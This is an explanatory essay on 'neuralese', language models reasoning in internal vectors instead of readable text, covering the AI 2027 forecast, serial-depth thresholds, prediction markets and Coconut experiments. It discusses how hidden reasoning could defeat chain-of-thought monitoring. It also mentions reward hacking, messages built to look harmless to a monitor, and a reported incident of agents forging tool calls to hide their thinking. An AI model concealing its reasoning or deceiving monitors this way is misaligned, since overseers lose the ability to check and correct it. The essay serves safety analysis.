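# When AI models will reason in vectors instead of words: forecasts of a neuralese breakthrough and their main uncertainties

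## The forecast and the terms it rests on

Neuralese is an informal term for long reasoning that an AI model carries out in its internal vectors (lists of thousands of numbers) without writing readable text along the way. It is still mostly a prospect. Today's language models do most of their longer reasoning in ordinary text. On a hard problem, a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back as it continues, and the people overseeing it can read them too. Developers have a reason to switch to vectors, which could carry much more from one step to the next than words do. But nobody can yet read such vectors reliably, so overseers would lose one of their better ways to see what a model is doing.

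*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a widely read month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, forecasts that neuralese will look much more worthwhile by April 2027 than it did when the scenario was written. The forecast is based on how a model produces text and how developers train it.

### How a transformer writes text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. It turns every token into a vector and sends the vector up through a stack of layers. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Specter Of Neuralese*, puts the number of layers in modern frontier models, the most capable models of their time, at "probably around 100". GPT-3 had 96. (Alexander, a blogger, is also one of the people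 who wrote *AI 2027*.)

Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Write $x_t^{(l)}$ for the vector at token position $t$ after $l$ layers. Then

$$x_t^{(l+1)} = x_t^{(l)} + f_l\big(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_t^{(l)}\big)$$

where $f_l$ stands for the work of the next layer. Its inputs include the vectors at earlier positions because every layer has an attention mechanism, which draws on what the model has already computed for the preceding text. At the top of the stack the model turns the last position's vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. This complete run through the layers is a forward pass. The software adds the new token to the text, and the next pass starts at the bottom again.

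In the formula, each layer can use only results from lower layers. Layer 60 at the current position can use what the model had computed for earlier positions by layer 59, but nothing from their layers 80 or 90. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of computations can be when each step needs the result of the one before, however much text the model is given. A model's serial depth is the number of computations that must follow one another before it has to write something down.

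Suppose a model has 100 layers and a problem takes 250 steps that must be done in order. One forward pass cannot finish it. Three passes could in principle, if each of the first two wrote out a result as text for the next to start from. In practice the model needs many more passes, because each one produces only a single token, which holds very little information.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. *What is neuralese?*, an explainer for beginners, compares a single forward pass to a snap answer and the chain of thought to a journal that the model fills in between passes. Alexander dates the practice to 2024. He says this text sits on a separate scratchpad rather than in the reply because it can run to hundreds of pages that no user wants to read, and because training goes better when the model keeps its thinking apart from its answers.

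Companies adopted the chain of thought to make models more capable, and Alexander considers its readability a lucky side effect. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a training run at OpenAI in which models cheated the grading system, and researchers caught them partly because the chain of thought contained the words "let's hack". Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from a chain of thought what a model is doing and why. It is limited even when the text is plain English, because thousands of copies of a model can write millions of pages, and other AI systems, which also make mistakes, have to do most of the reading.

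### Pre-training and post-training

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict existing text, which *AI 2027* puts at roughly one internet's worth. At every position in a document, the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Early on, the model learns little more than simple completions, such as "you" after "Pleased to meet". By the end, it knows a great deal and can imitate all sorts of writers, including people who think through a hard problem on paper. The model can train on all positions in a document at once, which matters a great deal for neuralese. Because the text already exists, the computer doesn't have to wait for the model's guess at the fifth token before starting on the sixth.

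Post-training covers the later stages. Part of it is still imitation, in which developers show the model instructions with good responses, so the text again exists in advance. Most of the rest is reinforcement learning on tasks. For example, the model attempts a coding problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. No finished text exists beforehand, so the model has to write its own attempt one token at a time. In the scenario, an AI system called Agent-2 spends early 2027 in almost continuous reinforcement learning on video games, coding challenges and research tasks, and it never really finishes training.

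### The forecast for April 2027

*AI 2027* was published in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In the story, thousands of copies of Agent-2 work as automated researchers and, in March 2027, help OpenBrain make several major algorithmic advances. One is a more efficient way for a model to learn from the results of its own high-effort work, and another is "neuralese recurrence and memory". OpenBrain builds both into its next model, Agent-3.

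Recurrence removes the restriction on serial depth. In ordinary generation, the next position starts from the vector that stands for the chosen token, $E(w_t)$. In the simplest recurrent version it starts from the model's own top-layer vector:

$$\text{ordinary: } x_{t+1}^{(0)} = E(w_t) \qquad\qquad \text{recurrent: } x_{t+1}^{(0)} = x_t^{(L)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers. In this step, called latent feedback, an internal vector replaces the sampled token. Whatever the model has worked out by its hundredth layer goes back to the bottom of the stack, and the reasoning can continue for many passes without producing any text. Each pass also hands on more information, since a token holds about 17 bits and a residual stream consists of thousands of numbers. The scenario's illustration comes from a 2024 paper by Hao and colleagues at Meta. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes this step as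 a chain of thought in the latent space that the model already uses within a single forward pass. "Latent" means internal, and latent reasoning is the general term for intermediate steps that a model takes in vectors and never writes out.

The other half of the forecast breakthrough is memory. Earlier agents kept text notes outside the model, whereas Agent-3 stores its long-term memory as a bundle of vectors. Some of its memory banks last only for a single task, while others serve all the agents that work for one person, one company or one type of job. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the older systems to a person with short-term memory loss, who can make slow progress on a mathematics problem only by writing everything down every few minutes.

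Because of this, overseers in the story can't read Agent-3's reasoning directly. They have to ask it to translate and summarise its own thoughts, or try to interpret the vectors with weak tools. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, whose neuralese is as hard for Agent-3 to understand as Agent-3's is for people. This is a problem because OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had not built neuralese into their frontier models by 2025. They guessed this was because "the performance gain is small relative to training inefficiencies introduced". The inefficiency arises when a model trains on text that already exists. An ordinary model can train on the whole sentence "This is an example" at once, because the input at each position is just the words so far. With recurrence, the input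 at each position also includes a vector from the previous position, which the model has to compute first. The computer therefore has to process the sentence one token at a time, which leaves much of its hardware idle.

That explanation covers pre-training and the imitation part of post-training, but not reinforcement learning, where the model writes token by token anyway. For reinforcement learning, they conjectured separately that the gains were limited with the techniques of the time, partly because post-training made up little of the whole training process.

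They then forecast that by April 2027 "the cost-benefit tradeoff looks much better for neuralese", because techniques will have improved and post-training will make up a larger fraction of training. They added the second reason later. In the wording that first circulated, the change came only from research that reduced the efficiency loss and increased the performance gain. The revision makes the forecast easier to check, since outsiders can at least try to estimate how developers divide their computing power between the stages of training.

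The explanation of why companies had held off is, as its wording admits, an outsider's guess about firms that publish little on the design of their best models. Alexander has since emphasized a different obstacle. He writes that unbounded looping would work if developers could train a model to do it, but that at present they cannot. A model learns to reason in text partly from the human reasoning in its training data, and there is no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors for it to imitate. If that is the main obstacle, cheaper training and a larger share for post-training will not be enough without a training method that works.

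### Four premises

Read strictly, the forecast stops at a better tradeoff. For a breakthrough like the one in the story, four things have to hold:

1. The gain is large, so that a model which passes vectors from step to step does clearly better than one which writes text.
2. The training cost falls, because researchers find ways around the one-token-at-a-time problem or learn to live with it.
3. Post-training takes a larger share of the computing power that goes into a model.
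4. Developers choose to use neuralese, although it makes their models harder to oversee.

The first three can partly substitute for one another, but the developers' willingness is essential. A big enough gain would justify a training cost that had barely fallen, and a larger share for post-training shrinks the part of training where the cost is highest. In the scenario, a race makes the developers willing. OpenBrain has a Chinese rival a few months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders are reluctant to give up capability for safety.

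The second premise also assumes that automated researchers help find the better techniques. In the story, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. A real developer with less help would probably need longer to find the same techniques. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. Through 2026 they mostly extended existing trends, but from 2027 on their dates depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which they call much less predictable.

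The April 2027 date for neuralese is loose, and the passage attaches no probability to it. The team's modal guess for artificial general intelligence, the single most likely year, was 2027, but their medians were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. A superhuman coder is a system that does any coding task as well as the best engineer at an AI company, but faster and more cheaply. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On the large questions, such as timelines, misalignment and the role of governments, they tried to say what they thought most likely, but they also filled in many particulars that they knew to be individually improbable. He doesn't list neuralese among the large questions. However, the statement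 about April 2027 appears in an explanatory box outside the narrative and uses the words "we are forecasting", so it seems fair to treat it as a forecast rather than as narrative detail.

As of 4 December 2026, the forecast date of April 2027 is about four months away. The closest thing to an early result is the reported use of looped layers in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Looped layers are a block of layers that the model runs several times before it produces the next token.

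### If neuralese does not arrive

Kokotajlo and colleagues named other developments that would have the same effect in their story. Developers might train models to think in artificial languages more efficient than English and hard for people to interpret. Or training English chains of thought to look nice might become standard practice, and models might then become good at sending each other messages that seem harmless to a monitor. There are small signs of the first development. Alexander mentions that some Chinese models reason in a mixture of English and Chinese, and that other models develop an odd jargon.

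Neither of these is neuralese, because the model still writes tokens and its serial depth between tokens doesn't change. If models reasoned in impenetrable jargon by April 2027, the technical forecast would be wrong, but much of the worry about oversight would be justified. The scenario also allows for the forecast to fail in a more hopeful way, with the first AIs to automate AI research still thinking in mostly faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

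## What counts as the breakthrough, and the dates people give for it

Whether neuralese arrives by April 2027 depends partly on the definition. People use the word for at least four different things, and those who give dates don't all mean the same one.

### Four things called neuralese

The four are looped layers, latent feedback, memory stored as vectors, and text that has drifted into a private shorthand. Latent feedback and vector memory can raise a model's serial depth without limit. Looped layers usually multiply it by a fixed number, and private shorthand doesn't change it.

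If one forward pass has a serial depth of $p$, a model that runs all its layers $k$ times per token reaches a depth of $k \times p$ before it has to output the token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (Arike, 2026) contrasts this with a classic recurrent network, an older design in which a hidden state builds up over the whole text. Arike, an AI safety researcher, presumes that after some number of loops, more processing of the same token stops helping, which would limit $k$ in practice.

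However, a small design change, having the loops share one cache, removes that limit. The attention mechanism reads from this cache, which stores what each layer computed for earlier positions. When each loop has its own part of the cache, the first loop at a new position can't use what the last loop computed at the previous position. Sharing the cache makes this possible, so a chain of hidden computation can run through the whole text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that depth in this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

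With latent feedback, each reasoning step adds $p$ to the depth, so the depth after $n$ steps is $n \times p$, and the architecture doesn't limit $n$. This is true even if the model also writes readable tokens as it reasons, because the vectors still form an unbroken path that bypasses the text.

Vector memory works over a longer period. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, call the depth of a model with a persistent, unreadable memory unbounded, because the stored vectors may contain the results of any amount of hidden work on earlier tasks. Such a model could write a plain English chain of thought on every task and still carry hidden reasoning from one task to the next. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat less worrying than latent feedback because the loop is much slower.

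Private shorthand leaves the depth at $p$ and only makes the text harder to follow.

### Counting serial operations

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, set a numerical threshold in the rules of a prediction market, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* An AI does not count as primarily using text if, while it generates an answer, information can pass through more than 100,000 serial operations without being turned into text. Roger defines text as output that at least some people can read and understand, made of discrete symbols that mostly stand for words or parts of words. The text does not have to describe the AI's reasoning faithfully.

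Roger counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications. Each layer of a standard transformer has an attention block and a second block that processes every position separately. He counts two operations per block, which makes four per layer and about 400 for a forward pass of GPT-3. For comparison, he notes that the human brain can do 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds if a neuron needs a millisecond to process a signal and fire.

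Arike adopted this approach in 2025 but lowered the limit to 10,000, because 100,000 already seemed to him a strong departure from how models worked. His example was Qwen3-235B, to his knowledge the deepest open transformer released that year. It has 94 layers, and Arike counts five serial operations in each, three in the attention block and two in the other:

$$94 \times 5 = 470 \qquad \frac{10{,}000}{470} \approx 21.3 \qquad \frac{100{,}000}{470} \approx 212.8$$

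The model would have to run all its layers 22 times before producing a token to exceed Arike's limit, and 213 times to exceed Roger's. Counting four operations per layer, as Roger does, raises those numbers to 27 and 266. GPT-3 would need about 25 runs to exceed Arike's limit and 250 to exceed Roger's.

These limits are hard to reach with looped layers. The highest loop count in the research that Arike surveys is 64, in a small experimental model. Latent feedback can reach them easily because each latent step counts as another pass. A model that replaced only 213 tokens of its chain of thought with vectors would exceed both limits, and chains of thought often run to many thousands of tokens. So the choice between 10,000 and 100,000 matters mostly for looped layers and hardly affects when one should expect latent feedback to count as neuralese.

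100,000 is probably too generous if the purpose is to keep models easy to oversee. Arike quotes Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has put the question to experts in circuit complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies what a computation of limited depth can do. They have agreed so far that a limit on depth only helps if it is very low. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound", which Arike takes to mean hundreds of layers. Some evidence also suggests that small increases in depth matter. Arike and his colleagues estimated that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without chain of thought, although he warns that the experiments had several confounders.

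Arike now thinks that a model needs less hidden reasoning to escape oversight than he used to think. In the 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents forged tool calls, the records of what an agent has asked other software to do. A model that can do this well only has to work out the forgery in secret, not a whole plan, and can then use the false record to hide further thinking. Arike doubts that twice the depth of GPT-4 is enough for a robust strategy of this kind, but says that ten or twenty times might be. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, but *The Specter Of Neuralese* uses 120 as an illustration. At five operations per layer, that makes 600 per pass, and ten to twenty times that is 6,000 to 12,000. This estimate is very rough, but it is around Arike's limit and far below Roger's.

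Numbers from different papers are also easy to confuse. Sheffield and colleagues, who did their work at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, count much smaller operations, each of which combines two 32-bit numbers into one. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a context of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

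The logarithms appear because a computer that adds n numbers in pairs needs only $\log_2 n$ rounds. With 94 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a context of about 262,000 tokens, each layer comes to 83 and the whole model to roughly 7,800. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by this measure. Arike's limit of 10,000 is in larger units, so it can't be compared directly with these figures. In the smaller units, his limit would be about 166,000 for the model just described, and Roger's about 2 million.

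Any such count also depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues treat a token as readable if the model learned its meaning in pre-training and developers have not since turned it into a code for something else. They accept such tokens even if reinforcement learning later makes the text hard to follow, because they want a measure that a company can calculate before it trains a model. The choice of what to accept can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall, Chughtai and colleagues, 2026) examines an open Google model that refines its text over up to 48 rounds. It estimates the model's depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if what passes between rounds is unreadable, and at 1.1 times if it is readable.

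### A line at any recurrence

The alternative is to define neuralese by recurrence itself, with no numerical threshold. A standard transformer can return to its lower layers only by way of words, so under this definition neuralese begins when a model sends vectors back instead. *categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this definition, which is also the closest to the one in *AI 2027*. The post concedes that most technical experts prefer a threshold, since a 128-layer model looped eight times is no harder to monitor than a model with 1,024 layers. But nobody has agreed on a threshold, and companies don't publish how many layers their best models have, so outsiders couldn't tell when a company had crossed it. The post compares the rule to the taboo on nuclear weapons, where countries would find it hard to agree on any other limit,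 even though the smallest nuclear bombs are weaker than the largest conventional ones.

This is a sensible argument about what companies should promise one another, but the categorical line works less well as a way to recognise a technical breakthrough. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. At five operations per layer, those 44 layers perform 220 operations, less than half as many as Qwen3-235B performs without any loop. Yet counting every loop would classify Nanbeige, but not Qwen, as a neuralese model.

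Two of the main prediction markets use versions of the categorical line. The market *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* requires an architecture in which an activation (an internal vector) can pass through at least part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a discrete state such as a token. Latent feedback qualifies even if the model also writes tokens, but recurrence that always goes through tokens doesn't, even if nobody can understand them. Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* only requires the model to process a latent vector a second time with the same weights before it writes any natural language. In November 2025, the market's creator confirmed that blocks of looped layers count.

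For a model the size of Qwen3-235B, the definitions lead to these answers:

| What the model does | Roger: over 100,000 operations | Arike: over 10,000 operations | "An arbitrary number of times" | Same weights reused once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all layers twice per token | No | No | No, if the number is fixed | Yes |
| Runs all layers 50 times per token | No | Yes | No, if the number is fixed | Yes |
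| Takes 1,000 latent feedback steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons at length in unreadable shorthand | Yes | No | No | No |

If OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth is right, the model would fall well short of both thresholds, but its reported looped layers would be enough for the weakest definition. Whether it meets the "arbitrary number" criterion would depend on whether the number of loops is adjustable.

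### The markets

Forecasts also conflate four dates. A company might first seriously try neuralese in a large model, then use such a model internally for real work, then release one, and only later might most leading models work this way. *AI 2027* covers two of these dates. It forecasts a better tradeoff by April 2027, which is closest to the date of a serious trial, but in its story OpenBrain builds neuralese into the model that does its research, which is internal use.

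No market covers the serious trial. The market on at least one leading model covers release or internal use, whichever comes first. It counts any of the three to five best models that the public can use or that a company is known to use internally for actual work, but excludes models used only for testing. A company could therefore use neuralese in secret for months before that use counted. A companion market, *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?*, applies the same criterion to general adoption. The market that counts looped blocks concerns only the best model, which the market's creator will pick mainly from results on reasoning tests.

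All three are on Manifold, a site where people bet play money and the price of an outcome serves as its probability. These were the prices:

| By | At least one leading model, 14 December 2025 | All leading models, 15 December 2025 | Best model, looped blocks count, 19 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 38% | 34% | 39% |
| 1 July 2027 | 50% | 50% | – |
| 1 January 2028 | 54% | 55% | 57% |
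| 1 July 2028 | 57% | 59% | – |
| 1 January 2029 | 66% | 62% | 65% |
| 1 January 2030 | 87% | 69% | – |
| Traders | 7 | 2 | 16 |

The prices are inconsistent with one another. The market on all leading models using neuralese should never be priced above the market on at least one using it, but for January and July 2028 it was. With only seven traders in one market and two in the other, nobody had corrected this. Oddly, the market with the weakest criterion also had nearly the same prices as the one with a much stricter criterion. This may be partly because the single best model has to qualify, but more likely, traders were betting on the general idea of neuralese rather than on each market's rules.

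With so few traders, one or two people can move a price a long way. At the end of October 2025, when the market on at least one leading model had three traders, its price for January 2027 was 28%. Six weeks later, after four more traders had joined, the price was 38%. The market on all leading models had a single trader at that time.

On Metaculus, a forecasting site where people submit probabilities without betting, the median answer to *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released to the public?* (2025) was 19 June 2027 in August 2025. Half of the probability lay between September 2026 and September 2028, and about 10% lay after the start of 2030. By mid-November 2025, the number of forecasters had grown from 13 to 49, and the estimate had moved later, to 1 December 2027. This forecast has the most participants of the dated forecasts. A few weeks later, the forecast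 on Manifold moved in the opposite direction.

Roger's market doesn't give a date for the breakthrough, because it concerns whichever AI system first speeds up AI progress by a factor of 30, whenever that happens. It put the chance that this system would primarily use text at 56% in May 2025, with nine traders, and 47% that December, with ten. The other 53% covers more than neuralese, because a system must also spend at least a million serial operations on its answer to count as primarily using text. A system that used fewer would not count, even if it reasoned entirely in text.

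Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese" instead of human language* uses a looser definition. It will resolve to "yes" if people can't follow a leading model's thinking by the end of 2030, and its creator would probably include a chain of thought that starts out as readable text and becomes unintelligible in training. The market stood at 86% in November 2025 and fell to 70% by February 2026, although only two more people had traded in between. A narrower Manifold market, *By what date will encoded reasoning via alien reasoning be demonstrated*, covers text in normal language whose concepts human experts can't follow. In May 2026, its two traders put the chance of this at 25% by July 2027 and 34% by 2030.

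The most recent of these prices is from May 2026, so none of them reflects the September report about Astra. If that report is accurate and the creator of the market that counts looped blocks judges Astra to be the best model, every remaining date in that market resolves to "yes", including January 2027, priced at 39%. That would be correct under the rules, but we would learn very little from it about neuralese in the sense of *AI 2027*.

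The dated forecasts put the halfway point between mid-2027 and the end of that year, a few months after April 2027. Their agreement is weak evidence for the *AI 2027* scenario, because the forecasters were few and were probably adjusting a date they had already read. The Metaculus question opened two months after *AI 2027* appeared and uses its phrase "neuralese recurrence", and the looser Manifold market is based on Alexander's commentary on the scenario.

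### Individual forecasts

In 2025, the programmer Taylor Lunt predicted in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that language models would still use a text chain of thought at the end of 2027. He gave no probability. His prediction concerns general practice, so it could hold even if one company had switched. It conflicts most directly with the market on all leading models, which stood at 55% for the same date.

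Lunt doesn't deny that neuralese would help. He compares a language model to a person who is allowed to write one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything about the problem. But he argues that a vector passed from step to step would still lose information unless it were about as large as the model's whole intermediate state. He thinks a proper solution would need a new architecture, and that recurrent models are too hard to train and too expensive to run for that to happen soon.

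The comparison exaggerates the problem, because attention keeps much of the model's earlier work available after each token. This weakens Lunt's case that models badly need a new architecture, but if anything it strengthens his forecast, because a model that already keeps much of its work has less to gain from switching. His point about training costs doesn't depend on the comparison.

Arike has been less definite. In 2025, after collecting arguments on both sides, he wrote that he was still not confident about whether neuralese would eventually win out. He leaned slightly more towards text than Roger's market, which was then at 47%. In September 2026, a day after the report about Astra, he found the situation less gloomy than the first reactions had suggested. He guessed that the model used three or four loops, and he took OpenAI's statement about its depth as a sign that models still needed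 their chain of thought for complex tasks. He gave no date for a change. He was still concerned mainly that developers might scale looped layers much further, though he didn't know whether hundreds of loops per token would be practical in a frontier model.

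## What a model gains by passing on vectors instead of words

Anyone who forecasts a date for neuralese assumes that a model reasons better, or at least more efficiently, when it passes vectors from one step to the next. The usual argument is that vectors have more bandwidth, meaning that each step can pass on more information. In theory the gain is enormous, but researchers have measured far smaller gains, mostly in speed.

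### The bandwidth argument

A token is a single choice from a fixed list. If the list has 100,000 entries, the choice can carry at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

The residual stream can hold much more information than a token. In Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, it consists of 5,120 numbers. At 16 bits each, they total 81,920 bits, nearly 5,000 times what a token can hold. *AI 2027* also compares the residual stream's capacity with a token's.

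A fairer ratio is lower, because not every bit of a stored number is meaningful. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) derives a theoretical advantage proportional to $d / \log |V|$, where $d$ is the length of the vector and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The ratio is 471 for Qwen3-14B, or about 1.6 useful bits per number. It falls to 377 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 236 for the 4-billion-parameter model, because smaller models have shorter vectors but the same vocabulary. If this theory held in practice, the largest models would gain most from latent feedback.

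But these ratios measure how much information a vector can hold, and a vector of random numbers can fill that capacity without holding anything useful. *Reflections on Neuralese* accepts that sampling a token discards almost all the information in the top-layer vector, but still expects real systems to fall well short of the theoretical ratio.

The comparison also leaves out attention, which keeps the model's earlier work available after it writes a token. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a 100-layer model has 100,000 stored sets of vectors, though each layer can use only what lower layers produced. Suppose the model is halfway through comparing three plans at layer 90. Layers 91 to 100 at later positions can use that unfinished comparison, which leaves only ten layers to work on it. To continue the comparison from the first layer, the model has to put it into words. The token bottleneck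 therefore limits serial depth much more than it limits the total amount of information.

Many intermediate results lose little when a model writes them as words. If the model has worked out that a variable equals 17, the token "17" contains all the information required for the next step. A twenty-word result requires twenty passes through the model, which is slow but loses nothing important. Vectors should help most with intermediate results that are hard to express briefly, such as a rough sense of which of several approaches looks promising.

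Part of the loss from sampling is easy to measure. Soft Thinking is a method that needs no extra training and feeds the model a weighted average of token embeddings in place of one token:

$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_{k} p_{t,k}\, E(k)$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $k$. If the model gives two words similar probabilities, the average preserves both. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, measured how often this happens in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats (about 0.26 bits), compared with 1 bit for an even choice between two words. The model nearly always gave almost all the probability to one token. When it did not, the choice was often between prepositions or punctuation marks. Replacing a mixed vector with the single most likely token left the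 model's internal state almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same direction).

Picking one token therefore discards very little of the model's prediction. It also discards anything in the top-layer vector that doesn't affect the next word, and this measurement doesn't show how much of that would be useful. QwQ-32B also learned to reason in text, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think that pre-training teaches models to commit to one token in their last layers. A model trained with latent feedback might put more into the vector. The Soft Thinking paper reported slight gains on mathematics tests, but *INTACT* (2026) notes that later work has contested them.

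### Why words may be hard to beat

One objection to the bandwidth argument is that natural language is a strong local optimum. A much better medium for reasoning may exist, but small steps away from text make a model worse, so training tends to keep it reasoning in text.

One reason is the obstacle Alexander emphasizes, that training data is full of reasoning in text but has no comparable collection of vector thoughts. Nobody could write such a collection, because vectors that are useful to one model mean nothing to another. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore treats direct training on the right vectors as infeasible. Researchers have to derive the vectors from text or from final answers.

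Learning from answers alone works on some small puzzles. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a training method that needs no written steps and tests it on two tasks, parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) and whether a path connects two points in a graph. In both, the latest vector can sum up everything that came before. It is unclear whether the method would work for a mathematical proof, where a step may draw on several earlier conclusions or revise one of them.

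Discrete symbols also correct small errors. When a model samples "17", the next pass receives the exact vector for "17", despite any small inaccuracies in the top-layer vector that produced it. Latent feedback passes those inaccuracies on, and they can add up over many steps, like noise in repeated copies of a tape. But with discrete symbols the model must commit to one, and if it picks the wrong one, it is wrong by a whole word and may build on the mistake.

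Finally, the model still has to produce text, such as an email or a program. It gains little by leaving words out of its reasoning if its internal concepts are close to words, and it has to translate them if they are far from words.

None of this rules out that neuralese could outperform reasoning in text. A model with latent feedback can still write text whenever text is better, so with perfect training it should never do worse. The argument is about how hard it is to train a model that already reasons well in English to use latent feedback well, and that has to be tested by experiment.

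### Coconut

The best-known experiment is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with two modes. In language mode, it writes tokens as usual. A special marker after the question switches it to latent mode, in which each pass takes the top-layer vector of the previous position as its input. A second marker switches it back to language mode to write the answer. The researchers fixed the number of latent steps in advance, after finding that letting the model decide when to stop worked about equally well.

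The difficult part is teaching the model to put something useful into the vectors. Hao and colleagues did this in stages, starting from written solutions. Take a problem with three written steps, and let two vectors replace each step:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 1 | 2 vectors, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 2 | 4 vectors, step 3, answer |
| 3 | 6 vectors, answer |

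At each stage, training scores the model only on the text that remains. The vectors only have to make the rest of the solution easier to predict, not reproduce the deleted sentences, so the model could in principle find a better way to represent a step than the human one. Training is slow because the model has to compute the vectors one after another, and each adjustment has to pass backwards through the whole chain.

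Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on three benchmarks. GSM8K contains school math word problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles with invented words, such as "every dax is a wug". They designed ProsQA themselves so that solving it requires a search through many branching paths. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of steps in brackets. A step is a token or a latent vector, and the count includes the answer but not pause tokens.

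| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens in place of vectors | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |

Coconut took between a third and a tenth as many steps as reasoning in text. It was almost 20 percentage points more accurate on ProsQA but almost 9 points less accurate on GSM8K.

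The third row shows a model trained in the same stages as Coconut, but with a blank "pause" token in place of each vector, so that nothing passed from the top of the stack back to the bottom. This model did as well as Coconut on ProsQA and the other logic test, the only two tests where Coconut beat text. Its gain over text must therefore have come from the staged training, which taught it to answer with less and less written help. The vectors did matter on GSM8K, where Coconut beat the pause-token model by 10 points, but text did better than both.

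Hao and colleagues also trained a model on the final stage alone, with no written steps to start from. It scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than a model that answered without reasoning. This fits the argument about missing training data, because even a model that ended up reasoning in vectors had to learn from text first.

The most relevant question for neuralese, in the sense of *AI 2027*, is whether longer chains of vectors give better answers, as longer chains of text often do. Accuracy on GSM8K rose when Hao and colleagues went from zero to one to two vectors per written step. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) extended the test from 6 vectors in total to 21 and found no further gain. Accuracy was 32.65% with both 6 and 21 vectors and never went above 33.5%, while the speed advantage fell from 3.1 times to 1.4.

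### Tests of whether the vectors do the reasoning

Hao and colleagues had a more ambitious explanation for the ProsQA results. A vector doesn't have to represent a single word, so it might hold several possible next steps at once, which the model could explore in parallel. They made the model switch to words after one or two vectors and looked at the probabilities it gave to possible next steps. In one puzzle, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one branch after the first vector, but after the second it gave 0.87 to a point on a different branch. A written chain of thought would probably have followed the first branch and got stuck.

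Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the training and then removed the vectors when they tested the model. If the vectors held a search in progress, accuracy should have collapsed. Instead it barely changed:

| Model | Written chain of thought | Coconut | Coconut without its vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
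| SmolLM2, 360 million | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

They also looked at what the vectors represented at each step. In a model that reasons in text, the correct next link in the chain is the most probable word at first, and the final answer becomes the most probable only at the end. In the Coconut model, the final answer was the most probable from the first step. The model had apparently learned to find the answer while reading the question and then carry it through the later steps. The first column also shows that by 1.7 billion parameters, text had almost caught up with vectors on the test built to favour them.

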